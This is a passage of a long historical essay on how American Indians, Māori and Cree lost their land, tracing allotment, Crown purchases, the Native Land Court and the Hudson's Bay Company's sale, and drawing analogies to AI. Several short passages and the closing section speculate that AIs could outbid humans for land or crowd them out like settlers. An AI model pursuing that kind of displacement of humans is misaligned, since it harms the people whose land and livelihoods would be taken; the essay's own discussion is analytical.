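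Besides the surplus sales, Indians lost land that had been allotted to them. Once an owner had a deed, he could sell his farm and the state could tax it, and many lost their farms to debts, unpaid taxes or swindlers. According to Perlego's *Dawes Act*, many supporters of allotment had hoped to protect Indians from losing more land, though others backed it to speed up the losses. Allotment was also supposed to turn Indians into farmers, but Indian farming declined. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty and allot a reservation without its people's consent.

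Allotment gave Indians the kind of title that settlers' law respected. People sometimes blame the earlier losses on the lack of such title, but a farm that its owner can sell is easier to lose than land that belongs to a whole nation, especially when the owner is poor and the buyer knows the law better.

### How much went, and how poor the rest is

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) was the first attempt to measure the loss nation by nation. It used treaties, court records, government maps and tribes' own publications to match each tribe's historical land in the contiguous United States with the land the tribe has today.

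"Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America" found that tribes once had a documented presence on 7.01 million square kilometres, or about 1.7 billion acres. Today they have a recognised presence on 427,000 square kilometres, a fall of 93.9%. The fall is 98.9% if land is counted once for every tribe that used it, but this makes the historical total nearly eight times the area on the map, so the figure reflects shared use more than acreage. Among the tribes in the data, 42.1% have no recognised land at all. The rest have an average of 2.6% of their former area, with a median of 0.4%. The average distance between a tribe's old and new lands is 239 kilometres.

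These totals are rough, with errors in both directions. Farrell and colleagues located historical land by county, so a tribe with territory in any part of a county counts as having been present in all of it, which overstates the loss. Missing records understate the loss, as does counting many tribes' losses only from the land they held just before their last forced move in the nineteenth century. The present-day figure, about 105 million acres, is twice what Indians owned in 1934 because it includes large areas that the census draws around former reservations in Oklahoma, where tribes own little of the land. As a measure of lost ownership, 93.9% is therefore probably too low.

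The evidence on how poor the remaining land is comes out less clearly:

| Present-day land compared with historical land | Difference |
|---|---|
| Days a year above 100°F | 1.8 more |
| Rain and snow | 23% less |
| Likelihood of lying over an oil or gas basin | 19% lower |
| Wildfire hazard | No clear difference on average |
| Organic carbon in the soil | No clear difference |
| Elevation | 21% lower |
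| Ruggedness | 29% lower |

Lower and flatter land is usually easier to farm, but less rain and more heat make farming harder. Farrell and colleagues point out that tribes' land can also look flatter because they lost the mountains they once used. The gap in oil and gas is about 4 percentage points, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Officials in the 1830s were not considering oil, and Oklahoma turned out to have a good deal of it. Averages like these may also depend on which tribes kept any land, because present-day rainfall can't be measured for a tribe that has none. The main loss was in the amount of land, and much of what remained was dry.

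### Conquest, elimination and the balance of power

From the 1980s a group of scholars, often called the New Western Historians, rewrote the frontier as a conquest. Patricia Limerick's *The Legacy of Conquest* (1987) treats the West as a place where peoples fought over property and still argue about the results. She rejected Turner's idea of a process that ended in 1890. Richard White's 1991 history of the region doesn't use the word "frontier". These historians are plainly right on the facts about land, and Turner's picture is hard to defend. But their work is about the West itself and doesn't settle whether the land raised wages in Boston, because the indirect safety valve could have worked just as well on stolen land.

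The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe offered a more general explanation, that settlers want land rather than labour, so the people already on it are in the way. Wolfe (2013) notes that colonists usually begin by trying to get Natives to work for them, but that this does not last outside a few industries, such as Spanish mining in the Andes. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) calls settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Elimination here includes removal and absorption as well as killing, so it covers allotment. California is harder to explain this way. Ranchers there depended on Indian workers, and state law let them force Indians to work, yet the killing was among the worst in the country. Wolfe's defenders can answer that the miners who arrived after 1848 had no use for those workers and soon outnumbered the ranchers.

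Ostler goes further than Wolfe and calls the removals genocide. He grants that officials did not set out to kill people and claimed to be saving them. He argues that it was still genocide because the policy lasted two decades and officials never considered halting it once they could see it was destroying communities. Many historians prefer "ethnic cleansing", and the disagreement is largely about whether knowingly accepting deaths amounts to intending them. The government mainly wanted land, and its policy killed about one in six of the people it moved.

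Other historians object that accounts of conquest make the outcome look settled from the start. White's earlier research on the Great Lakes before 1815 described a "middle ground" where neither Indians nor Europeans could impose their will, so they traded, intermarried and bargained. Pekka Hämäläinen writes of a Comanche empire that dominated Spanish and Mexican settlements on the southern plains into the nineteenth century, and Ostler describes the Osages as the strongest people in their region for decades. This work is consistent with Marshall's remark about rival European powers, and it fits Wolfe's theory better than it first seems to. Indians did best where newcomers were few or needed them as allies, trading partners or workers, and lost ground quickly when settlers arrived in large numbers and needed only the land.

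The Supreme Court began using Marshall's 1832 opinion again in the second half of the twentieth century, and the opinion is now the tribes' strongest legal argument against state governments. The Cherokee Nation has about 450,000 citizens, and other people still own most of their ancestors' land in Georgia.

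## New Zealand: relief for British emigrants, loss for Māori

British emigration to New Zealand was meant to relieve poverty in Britain, and it took most of the country from the Māori, a Polynesian people who had lived there for centuries. In 1840 the Māori owned nearly all of New Zealand's 66 million acres, and that year the British government promised in a treaty that they could keep their land for as long as they wished. By 1900 they had about 8 million acres.

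### Wakefield's price for land

Edward Gibbon Wakefield worked out the plan in Newgate prison in London. According to AM Digital's *Emigrant Dreams, Colonial Realities*, he was sentenced to three years in 1827 for abducting a fifteen-year-old schoolgirl and forcing her to marry him, in the hope that her rich father would help him into politics. In prison he read economics and began to see colonies as a cure for overpopulation. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, he thought Britain had too much labour and capital, so wages were low, many people had no work, and revolution was a danger. In his view, the colonies had so much cheap land that anyone could buy a farm, so settlers scattered and employers could not find workers.

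Wakefield objected to free land because it let workers refuse low wages, which is why Turner later praised it. In 1829 he proposed that colonial governments should sell all their land and spend the money on bringing out labourers. According to the Dictionary of NZ Biography's *Edward Gibbon Wakefield*, he first wanted a fixed price of £2 an acre and then decided that each colony needed its own "sufficient price", high enough that a new arrival would work for wages for some years before he could afford a farm. Blackwood's Magazine's *The Wakefield System of Colonisation* describes the fund for labourers' passages as only a subordinate part of the plan.

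Suppose a man with capital buys 100 acres at £2 an acre, and a passage costs £20. His £200 pays for ten labourers to come out, some of whom work for him. When they have saved enough to buy land, their money pays for more to come. This system solved the problem Malthus had raised, that the poorest could not pay to leave. But it also meant that the colony offered labourers less than Turner's West did, because they had to spend years making someone else's farm profitable.

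Steer writes in *On Systematic Colonization and the Culture of Settler Colonialism* that colonists first tried systematic colonization in South Australia in 1836, then more extensively in New Zealand from 1839, when Wakefield and other influential London businessmen launched the New Zealand Company. New Zealand could relieve Britain only a little. By 1896 it had about 703,000 settlers, many of them born there, and even emigration to all destinations probably raised British wages by only 7% to 14%.

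### Two texts of one treaty

The Company sent agents to make land deals with Māori before Britain had any government there. Boast's *Te tango whenua* explains that chiefs may have seen many such early deals as letting newcomers share the land in return for goods, while the chiefs kept their own rights to it. A government commissioner later accepted the Company's claims at Wellington and Nelson and rejected others.

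The historian Ward (1997), in *National Overview*, argues that the British government stepped in mainly to take the land trade away from private settlers. Officials in London wrongly believed that Māori had already sold much of their land and lost most of their independence, so they expected to protect a people whom settlers had overwhelmed. The first chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi on 6 February 1840, and more than 500 signed in all. Its English and Māori texts differ.

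| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | The chiefs give the Queen sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, the right to govern |
| Article 2 | Māori keep "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries | Māori keep *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their lands and treasures |
| Article 3 | Māori gain the rights of British subjects | Māori gain the rights of British subjects |

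Only 39 chiefs signed the English text, according to Te Papa's *The content of the Treaty of Waitangi*. The Māori language had no direct equivalent of "sovereignty", so the translators used *kāwanatanga*, a word they had formed from the English "governor". NZHistory explains that Māori knew the word from the Bible and from the governor of New South Wales, who had no power over them. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* reports that those who explained the treaty to the chiefs emphasised the Queen's protection and played down how much authority she would gain.

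Many scholars have concluded that the chiefs let the Queen govern British settlers and kept the right to govern their own people. 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) reports that the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, agreed in 2014 that Māori had never ceded sovereignty. But in 1987 Robin Cooke, president of the Court of Appeal, had summarised the treaty as meaning that the Queen was to govern and Māori were to be her subjects, in return for protection of their chieftainship and possessions.

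Both texts let Māori keep their land until they chose to sell it, but the difference between them affects who would choose. If chiefs and their tribes kept full authority over the land, they could stop a member from selling part of it. "Possession" could more easily mean that each owner was free to sell.

### Buying two-thirds of the country

Article 2 also gave the Crown the sole right to buy Māori land, as the United States had with Indian land. Boast thinks the government adopted this rule mostly because it was standard in British colonies, and partly to protect Māori from private buyers. The rule also let the government buy land cheaply, sell it to settlers at a higher price, and use the profit to bring out more immigrants. Underpaying Māori therefore helped pay for the emigration that relieved Britain.

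According to the NZ Herald, the tribe Ngāti Pāoa sold 6,000 acres of the Auckland waterfront for cash and goods worth £358, or about 1 shilling and 2 pence an acre. At the £2 an acre that Wakefield first proposed, the same land would have sold for £12,000. Much of the difference would have gone on surveys, roads and officials, and the settlers' arrival helped raise the land's value.

The Crown bought about two-thirds of New Zealand by written deed between 1840 and 1865, including nearly all of the South Island. Donald McLean, who ran the purchase office, persuaded many chiefs to accept low prices by arguing that British settlers would make them richer. Sellers usually expected to keep enough land to live on, but the deeds were often vague about these reserves, many of which turned out to be tiny or hard to reach. Ngāi Tahu, who had owned most of the South Island, pursued that grievance until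 1998.

The land and Māori population figures below come mostly from Coleman, Dixon and Maré (2005), and the settler figures mostly from *Māori Population Decline* on newzealandwars.co.nz. I estimated the last land figure by subtracting the 3 million acres that Ward says buyers acquired in the 1890s.

| | Māori | Settlers | Land still Māori-owned | Share of the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 70,000–90,000 | 2,000 | 66 million acres | nearly 100% |
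| About 1860 | 56,000 | 60,000 | 21 million acres | 32% |
| About 1890 | 44,000 | 607,000 | 11 million acres | 17% |
| About 1900 | 46,000 | more than 700,000 | 8 million acres | 12% |

The totals overstate the harm the early purchases did to Māori and understate the harm of the later ones. Few Māori lived in the South Island, which accounts for most of the land sold by 1860. Most lived in the North Island, where they still owned 80% of the land in 1860 but only 40% in 1890. Te Ao Māori News' *Maori Land Court turns 159* (2024) gives the same two percentages but says the fall took 20 years, whereas Ward's district figures show it took 30.

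### War and confiscation

In the 1850s many North Island tribes stopped wanting to sell land. Several joined to support a Māori king, in a movement called the Kīngitanga, and placed their land under his protection so that no faction could sell it. Government agents responded by trying harder to persuade some of a block's owners to sell, hoping the others would then agree. In 1860 the governor sent troops to Waitara, in Taranaki, to enforce a purchase from one such faction. In 1863 Governor George Grey invaded the Waikato, the centre of the Kīngitanga. Ward thinks Grey and the colony's politicians were most to blame because London had offered them the option of recognising the movement. They did not seriously pursue it, since it would have kept settlers out of the Waikato.

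Parliament then passed a law in 1863 that allowed the government to confiscate the land of tribes in rebellion. The government confiscated 3.2 million acres, later returned 0.8 million and paid for another 0.8 million. Some of the land belonged to tribes that had fought on the government's side, and returned land did not always go to its original owners. Sir William Martin, a former chief justice, warned that year that confiscation in Ireland had left only a "brooding sense of wrong". By 1869 McLean, now the minister responsible for Māori affairs, agreed that the confiscations had been an expensive mistake.

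The 1.6 million acres that the government neither returned nor paid for were less than 3% of what Māori lost between 1840 and 1900, and even the full 3.2 million acres confiscated were between 5% and 6%. But the confiscated land included some of the best in the country. In the Waikato district the Māori share fell from 91% in 1860 to 17% in 1890, and in Taranaki from 96% to 28%. Because confiscation came after a war, many of these families also lost relatives and homes.

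### The Native Land Court

The colony's parliament also changed how Māori owned land. Laws passed in 1862 and 1865 ended the Crown's sole right to buy Māori land and set up a Native Land Court. Māori could now sell to anyone once the court had replaced their customary title, under which a whole community held overlapping rights, with a deed like those settlers held. Eleven Māori served as judges under the first law, but the second demoted them to assessors who advised settler judges.

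The court's judges heard rival claims to a block of land and decided who the owners were. They then issued a certificate of title, which the owners exchanged for a Crown grant, after which they could farm, lease, mortgage or sell the land. Going to court was optional only in theory, because any person who claimed a share could ask for a hearing, and everyone else with an interest then had to attend or risk losing theirs.

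Hearings were slow and expensive. The survey alone could cost 20% to 25% of what the land was worth, and owners had to pay for food and lodging in a distant town for weeks or months. Wī Pere, a chief from the Gisborne region, told a commission in 1891 that some people's bill for provisions at the court in Cambridge had equalled the value of their land. Boast calls this an extreme case.

At first the court could usually name no more than ten owners for a block, however many people lived on it. Lawmakers may have meant the ten to act as trustees for the rest, but in law they were the outright owners and could sell without asking anyone. In Hawke's Bay, storekeepers gave chiefs credit for building materials, fencing wire, brandy and suits, and many chiefs then sold land to pay their debts. In 1867 the official G. S. Cooper reported that some had been tempted into borrowing "to an extent almost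 incredible".

Parliament abolished the ten-owner rule in 1873 and had the court list every owner. This was fairer, but it also let each owner sell a share separately. Ward calls this "pseudo-individualisation", because owners got shares on paper rather than farms marked out on the ground. Government agents bought as many shares as they could, then asked the court to divide the block between the Crown and those who had refused to sell. They often repeated the process with the remaining owners.

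Suppose 100 people own equal shares in 1,000 acres, and each time the agents come, 60% of the remaining owners refuse to sell. After the first visit, 60 people own 600 acres. After the second, 36 own 360, and after the fourth, about 13 own 130. By then 87% of the land has been sold, although most of the remaining owners refused every time. If the tribe had decided by majority vote, it would have kept all the land.

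People who expected the agents to return also had little reason to fence or plant land that might end up on the wrong side of the next boundary. Ward thinks this harmed Māori as much as the loss of the land itself. Humans on an Earth crowded with AIs could face a similar danger. If AIs could outbid everyone for land, each owner might gain by selling, but humans as a group could end up with almost none.

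### What caused the loss

Very roughly, Māori lost 58 million acres between 1840 and 1900. About 45 million had been lost by 1860, nearly all through Crown purchases, and about 11 million more were lost in the sales of 1865 to 1899. Confiscation accounts for most of the remainder. Sales therefore made up about 95% of the loss, but other pressures affected who sold and at what price.

Settlers didn't outnumber Māori until about 1860, so numbers cannot explain the early purchases. Numbers mattered more afterwards, as gold rushes in the early 1860s and assisted immigration in the 1870s raised the settler population to almost 300,000 by 1874 and about 433,000 by 1878. By 1865 London had also handed policy towards Māori to ministers whom settlers had elected. In Fiji, officials in London kept control after 1870. They rejected most settlers' claims and returned most of the land to Fijians, partly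 because they had seen what happened in New Zealand. This comparison suggests that who governed mattered a great deal, although Fiji also attracted far fewer settlers.

Te Ara's *Early population estimates* puts the Māori population at 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840 and about 60,000 in 1858. New infections caused most of the deaths. Wars between tribes armed with muskets had killed many others in the 1820s and 1830s. Even if the Māori population had stayed at 80,000, settlers would have outnumbered them by nearly four to one in 1874. Immigration therefore did more than disease to change the balance of population, though disease also weakened Māori resistance.

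Land loss does not seem to have held down the Māori population, as it probably did the American Indian population. Māori numbers fell fastest between 1840 and 1860, before most North Island tribes had lost much land, and began to grow in the late 1890s, while land sales continued. Growing immunity is the most likely explanation for the recovery. Land loss probably did more to keep Māori poor than to limit their numbers. Between 1925 and 1945, more than 90 of every 1,000 Māori babies died, three times the rate among other New Zealanders.

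Māori kept their land longest where tribes could keep buyers out. In the King Country, where the Kīngitanga retreated after the war and closed its borders, Māori still owned 81% of the land in 1890, and in the mountains of the Urewera they owned 85%. In neighbouring Hawke's Bay and Wairarapa, where settlers were well established and debt was common, they owned 26%. The King Country and the Urewera were also remote and hilly, which made them less attractive to buyers. But after the King Country opened to buyers, the Māori share there fell to 47% by 1910, which suggests that remoteness had not been its only protection.

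Māori who still owned land sometimes gained from immigration. The Dominion (1911), a settler newspaper, complained that between 1895 and 1908 the value of Māori land rose by about £8.5 million even though its area shrank by 3 million acres, and called this a "free gift" from hard-working settlers. Its figures imply that the value of an acre rose roughly fivefold in thirteen years. Most Māori had sold before prices rose, so most of the gain went to the settlers who bought their land.

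### How free were the sales?

Historians agree on roughly how much land Māori sold but disagree about how far the sales were voluntary. Some evidence supports the view that many were. Chiefs often wanted settlers nearby for trade. Ward grants that there was real tension between Māori individuals and their wider families, and that some people used the court to strengthen their own position. In 1873 a commission of two Māori and two settlers investigated sales in Hawke's Bay. Its chairman, a Supreme Court judge, rejected claims that buyers had committed fraud but strongly criticised the court. Boast adds that the court was more independent of the government than its critics allow. At Tauranga, for example, it heard cases that ministers had told it to leave alone.

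Aroha Harris, a historian quoted by Te Ao Māori News, sees the court as a legal process "designed for the wholesale transfer of Māori land" to settlers. Coleman and colleagues write that few sellers invested the proceeds, partly because the court was expensive and the prices they received were low. Spenser von Sturmer, a resident magistrate in the far north, blamed Māori themselves, calling them "reckless and improvident", though in other reports he praised how quickly they adopted new crops and how much they earned from digging kauri gum.

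The effects of changing the rules are better evidence than what either side said. In 1900 Parliament gave control of land sales to regional boards that Māori helped to elect, and new sales stopped. Leasing also slowed, settlers grew impatient, and within a few years the government was buying again. A 1909 law required the owners of a block to decide on sales at a public meeting, but the government exempted itself in 1913. According to an official memorandum of 1921, which Ward quotes, it did so because owners were "keenly averse to selling" and it was impossible to buy from them at meetings, so agents had to buy from individuals.

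Many individual Māori therefore chose to sell, often to pay a debt or buy clothes for their children. But communities that could decide together usually refused, and the government kept taking that power away. Robert Stout, a former premier, admitted in 1894 that "bit by bit this Treaty had been violated".

### Recovery and repayment

The Māori population reached its lowest point, about 42,000, in 1896, when many settlers believed that Māori were dying out. By 1951 there were about 116,000, and in the 2023 census 887,493 people identified as Māori, according to maorilanguage.info's *FAQ about Māori Population*. Part of the increase comes from a change in definition, since officials mostly counted people with at least half Māori ancestry until the 1980s, and people now decide for themselves whether they are Māori. Māori land ownership did not recover in the same way. In 1986 Māori owned 2.6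 million acres, or about 4% of the country.

Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, and ten years later let it hear claims about events since 1840. The Tribunal investigates claims and makes recommendations, and the government negotiates a settlement with each group, which usually includes an apology, some land and money. Ngāi Tahu settled for $170 million in 1998. By January 2023, according to the NZ Herald, the government had passed 86 settlements into law, worth just over $2.6 billion. That is about $2,900 for each person who identified as Māori that year.

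Martin Fisher, who lectures at the University of Canterbury, told the NZ Herald that tribes had received less than 1% of the value of the land that the Crown improperly acquired in settlements. Any such estimate depends on how the land is valued, and nobody can say how much Māori would have sold under fair rules. The government does not claim that the settlements cover the loss. Te Tari Whakatau, the office that negotiates them, says in *Treaty Settlements* that full compensation would be too great a burden on present and future taxpayers. It bases its offers on how much land a group lost, how serious the Crown's breaches were, and what similar groups have already received.

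Treaty settlements are still unfinished. Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026) lists five tribes whose settlements became law in the year to June 2026. Ngāpuhi, in whose territory the first chiefs signed the treaty, did not agree on terms for negotiating until December 2025.

In Australia the British government made no treaty with the Aboriginal peoples. It treated the land as the Crown's from the start and sold or granted it without buying it from them. When the settler John Batman signed an agreement with Aboriginal people in 1835 for land around what is now Melbourne, the governor declared it void. South Australia therefore raised its Wakefield fund by selling land it had not paid Aboriginal people for. Australia's High Court did not recognise Aboriginal title until 1992, in a case brought by Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders, 17 years after Māori became able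 to bring claims under their treaty.

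## The Hudson's Bay Company lands: two centuries of trade before settlement

In New Zealand, settlers outnumbered Māori about twenty years after the Treaty of Waitangi. In what is now Canada, the Hudson's Bay Company claimed a much larger territory in 1670, and two centuries later Native peoples still lived on nearly all of it. The Company's charter from Charles II gave it ownership of the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, more than a third of modern Canada, and sole trading rights there. Nobody consulted the people who lived there, but the claim made little difference to them at first because the Company wanted furs.

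### Why the Company left the land alone

The economists Carlos and Lewis, who have studied the Company's account books, note that the best pelts come only from places with severe winters. Those winters also made the land almost useless to European farmers. At York Factory, the Company's largest post, the subsoil stays frozen all year. The prairies to the south-west had better soil, but they lay hundreds of miles upriver from a port that ice closed for most of the year.

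The Earl of Selkirk tried to settle the Company's land anyway, and from 1812 he sent poor Scots and Irish, some of them evicted tenants, to the Red River near modern Winnipeg. The colonists got through their first winters by moving south to live near the bison hunters. In 1870 the colony had only about 12,000 people, most of them Métis, people of mixed Native and European descent.

The Company also depended on Native people. Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Agents of their Own Desires*, describe a trade in which Native hunters did all the trapping, brought the pelts to the coast and supplied the posts with fish and game. The area that traded at York Factory covered nearly a million square kilometres and had perhaps 8,600 people, mostly Cree and Assiniboine. Neither side could coerce the other. War interrupted the supply of furs, so the managers tried to keep the peace and set up separate posts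 for peoples who were enemies. Each year the committee in London reminded the managers to treat the natives "with Civility", according to *Sharing the Land at Moose Factory* (2017).

### What hunters earned

The Company kept its accounts in "made beaver", the value of one prime beaver skin. A blanket cost 7 and a gallon of brandy 4. Managers usually charged more than these official prices, so Carlos and Lewis measure what hunters actually got. In 1730 hunters brought in furs worth 47,656 made beaver. They received goods worth 31,834 and gifts worth 1,900, together 71% of the value of the furs.

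This figure stayed near 70% until French traders began to intercept the hunters on their way to the Bay in the 1730s. By the early 1750s it was 115%, so hunters were getting about 62% more goods for the same furs. Over a similar period, the London price of a beaver pelt rose 133%, from an average of about 5.3 shillings in 1713–22 to 12.3 shillings in 1750–54. Competition forced the Company to share part of this gain with the hunters. Before the French arrived, hunters had bargained mainly over quality, rejecting goods they thought poor. In 1714 the Company in London told the governor at York Factory to sell Brazilian tobacco to his own men only if it was too damaged for Indians to buy.

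As furs became more valuable, the hunters' spending changed.

| Share of spending at York Factory | 1740 | 1770 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, tools and other producer goods | 44% | 34% |
| Household goods | 9% | 7% |
| Alcohol and tobacco | 24% | 33% |
| Cloth, beads and other luxuries | 23% | 27% |

Before 1720 producer goods had taken more than 60%. Carlos and Lewis find that when fur prices rose, Native hunters traded more furs and spent a larger share on luxuries. Many historians had thought that hunters wanted a fixed amount of European goods and would trap less when prices rose. In reviews of Carlos and Lewis's book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Binnema (2012) calls this evidence compelling, while Stephen (2012) is less sure, because the conclusion about effort depends on estimates of how many furs the French took, how many beaver were left and how long it took to trap one.

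### As well off as English workers?

Carlos and Lewis (2010), in *Property Rights, Standards of Living, and Economic Growth*, conclude that Native people's standard of living in 1740 was similar to that of wage workers in London. They think the Native diet was much better, since it contained far more meat than poor English families could afford. Native clothing was at least as good, but housing was worse and luxuries were fewer.

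The clothing figures show how hard the comparison is. eCampusOntario's *Economics of Fur Trade*, a chapter of a 2024 textbook, explains that Carlos and Lewis counted the moose hides and deerskins a family of five needed, valued them in beaver at York Factory, and converted the beaver at 5 shillings each. The clothes came to £13, or 52 beaver pelts, compared with £1.2 for a low-paid English family. But leather was plentiful on the Bay, and according to the chapter, English people probably would not have wanted to wear it. The comparison of living costs also depends on whose spending patterns are used. The gap is 8% to 22% in one direction with Native patterns, and 10% to 24% in the other with English ones. Stephen thinks Carlos and Lewis are comparing things that are too different to compare.

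The evidence therefore can't support a claim much stronger than "similar". The fur trade also explains only part of the result. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, fishing and other traditional work took at least 75% to 80% of Native labour. People ate well mainly because they still had their land, and the trade added guns, kettles, cloth and tobacco.

### Brandy, beaver and smallpox

Alcohol did little harm at York Factory in 1740. The hunters received 458 gallons that year, about 0.05 gallons per person in the area, compared with the 1.4 gallons of gin per person that the English were drinking. If only the 5% or so of people who took part in the trade drank it, each had about 100 small drinks a year. The harm came later and further inland, when the North West Company of Montreal competed with the Hudson's Bay Company from about 1779 to 1821. According to eCampusOntario, traders in that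 period bullied Native people and plied them with alcohol.

When the two companies merged in 1821, the new monopoly discouraged drinking, vaccinated Native communities and made some effort to conserve animals. It also kept fur prices low and paid in credit, which hunters could spend only at its own posts.

Higher prices also damaged the stock of beaver. Carlos and Lewis use a standard formula,

yearly growth = aX(1 − X/K),

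where X is the number of beaver, K is the most the land can support, and a is the fastest rate at which they can multiply. Growth is greatest when X is half of K, so that is the stock that lets hunters take the most every year. Their simulations put the beaver near that level until the 1730s and at about half of it afterwards. At a quarter of K, the yearly growth is 25% below its maximum, so hunters who want the stock to last must take a quarter fewer. Deliveries to York Factory fell by more than that, from about 34,300 a year in 1740–43 to 15,500 in the 1760s, though some of the missing furs went to rival traders.

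Hunters could have held back, but a beaver spared this year might feed somebody else next year, because local custom let any hungry traveller kill beaver on another band's territory for food, though not for trade. The custom protected families from starvation. Binnema notes that Carlos and Lewis wrongly assume beaver have no important predators except people. That mistake affects the estimated size of the decline more than whether it happened, since deliveries at Fort Albany also fell, from about 23,000 a year in 1748–49 to 3,600 in 1770.

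The worst disaster was a smallpox epidemic that spread north through Native trade and warfare, not through trade with the Company. NiCHE's *Quarantine in the Northwest* traces it to Mexico City in 1779, and it reached the Company's inland posts in late 1781. Traders reported that it killed between half and nine-tenths of the people, but Carlos and Lewis (2011), in *Mortality from Smallpox*, think the true figure was probably under 20%.

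The journals of two inland posts, whose surrounding area had about 4,300 people, record 88 smallpox deaths that the Company's men saw or heard of from each other and 15 specific deaths that Native visitors reported. They also record whole tents of dead, estimated at 344 to 483 people, which brings the total to between 447 and 586. Adding a guess of 200 to 350 for vaguer reports gives 15% to 22% of the population. Smallpox also killed only 15% to 35% of unvaccinated patients in modern outbreaks, so a death rate of 90% is hard to believe.

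A count of reported deaths misses families who all died, leaving nobody to report it. Hunters who fall sick together may also starve, or die because nobody can nurse them, which would make the modern rates too low. But Carlos and Lewis get a similar answer from the volume of furs traded afterwards and from estimates of the population before and after. Even a loss of a fifth in one winter was a catastrophe, though the survivors kept their land and the Company still needed them.

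### The Company sells its claim

Frederick Jackson Turner, in 1891, and the Canadian economist Harold Innis, in 1930, treated the fur trade as a first stage of settlement. *The Indian and the Fur Trade* describes how later historians rejected this view and saw the trade as a distinct relationship between Native people and Europeans. The two centuries on Hudson Bay support the later historians, because the trade brought in so few settlers. However, the company's charter made it easy to hand the region to people who wanted farms.

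In 1869 the Company agreed to give up its territory to Canada for £300,000, while keeping the land around its posts and a twentieth of the fertile area. The Métis of Red River resisted under Louis Riel and won a small province of their own, Manitoba, before the transfer took effect in July 1870. The Cree received nothing from the sale. At treaty talks in 1874, a chief named Pasqua told a Company official that his people wanted the £300,000.

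Between 1871 and 1877 Canada made seven numbered treaties with the nations between Lake Superior and the Rocky Mountains. The nations gave up their claim to the land in return for reserves, often of one square mile for a family of five, yearly payments of about $5 a person, and help to start farming. Many chiefs had good reason to want help with farming because the bison were getting scarce. In 1876 Canada's negotiators for Treaty 6 also promised the Cree assistance in a famine.

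### Hunger on the plains

Three years later the bison had nearly disappeared from the Canadian plains. Commercial hunters on both sides of the border had killed them for hides and for the dried meat that fed the fur trade. In 1880 Lawrence Clarke, a Company officer, wrote that the Cree near Fort Carlton got "just enough food to keep soul and body together" and that sickness among them would be dreadful. *An Unsettling Prairie History* (Plummer 2013) describes how tuberculosis and other infections followed.

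The historian James Daschuk, whose 2013 book *Clearing the Plains* made this famine widely known, argues that officials let it happen and used it. He writes that it was more than "the simple Malthusian equation of too many people and too few bison", because the authorities withheld food they had (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, *Clearing the Plains*, 2016). John A. Macdonald, the prime minister, told Parliament in 1882 that, to save money, officials were refusing food until Indians were "on the verge of starvation". Big Bear, a Cree chief who had refused Treaty 6 for six years, signed it that December because his followers were starving.

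The Cree had a written promise of help, so the government isn't excused by the fact that few Canadians could count on public relief in the 1880s. Nobody knows how many people died, though on some reserves it may have been a third within five or six years.

Most of Daschuk's critics accept that officials withheld food. Mosby (2015), in *Clearing the Plains and Changing the National Conversation*, admires the book but points out that First Nations historians had told the story for decades, and that Sarah Carter, Maureen Lux and John Tobias had already written about the policies. Mosby also notes that Daschuk used the term "ethnic cleansing" in the book and "genocide" in a newspaper article. Shekon Neechie's *Clearing the Plains of Accountability* (2018) argues that Daschuk excuses Edgar Dewdney, the Indian Commissioner who ran the policy, by treating him as a mere servant of Ottawa. An extract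 that the University of Saskatchewan reproduces adds that Dewdney had a personal interest in the policy's success. If so, local officials deserve more of the blame, but the article does not dispute that Macdonald approved.

### The condition that failed first

The first change was that farmers began to want the land. In the late 1850s two expeditions, one British and one Canadian, reported a broad belt of good soil on the prairies. Ontario was running out of cheap farmland, and many farmers' sons were leaving for the United States. Canadian politicians wanted the West partly as a safety valve of their own and partly because they feared the Americans would take it first.

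At that point the Company still needed Native hunters, and reaching the prairies was still expensive. Neither fact protected Native people for long. The Company's need for hunters protected them only until 1870, when Canada took over the territory and had little use for them. Humans might be in the same position if some AIs depended on human workers but other, more powerful AIs wanted the land.

The other protections failed within fifteen years. The loss of the bison made people on the plains dependent on rations by 1880, so they could no longer bargain by staying away. The railway crossed the prairies in 1883, and settlers and soldiers could then travel there cheaply. Troops from Ontario had needed about three months to reach Red River in 1870, but when Métis and some Cree took up arms in 1885, the first troops arrived on the prairies in under two weeks. By 1911 the three prairie provinces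 had about 1.3 million people, almost all of them settlers or their children.

Further north, where nobody wanted to farm, the Cree kept the use of their land for much longer. When beaver ran low around James Bay in the 1930s, the Company, the Cree and the governments set up reserves where only the Cree could trap, and eCampusOntario reports that beaver numbers recovered quickly. By then furs mattered far less to the Canadian economy than they once had, so the Cree's usefulness as trappers cannot be the main reason they kept the land. Outsiders did not want it until 1971, when Quebec announced a huge hydroelectric scheme on its rivers. The Cree sued, and in 1975 they signed an agreement that gave them money, hunting rights and control over part of the area.

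The Cree of James Bay had never signed a numbered treaty, so they still had a claim to bargain over. In *Institutional Drift, Property Rights, and Economic Development*, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones find this advantage more generally in Canada. Indigenous communities in regions that were settled without treaties now have higher incomes than those whose ancestors signed. Feir and colleagues attribute the difference to court rulings and constitutional changes that recognised Aboriginal title, which gave more bargaining power to communities that had never surrendered it.

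## Would AIs that expand into space leave Earth to humans?

The Cree of James Bay kept the use of their land as long as outsiders saw no use for it. Many people who expect AIs to leave Earth to humans think humans would be protected in the same way, because AIs will find better energy and minerals elsewhere. Others think AIs would leave human property alone even if they wanted it, because they would lose more than they gained by robbing humans. Critics of both views doubt that either reason would hold unless the AIs also cared about humans.

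### A treeline between humans and AIs

*The Limits to AIs*, an essay the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with help from the AI model Claude, starts from a 1934 experiment by the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause. When Gause put two species of single-celled animal in one flask with one supply of food, one species died out. Bardi fears the same could happen to humans and AIs if both depend on the same sunlit land, humans for crops and AIs for solar panels.

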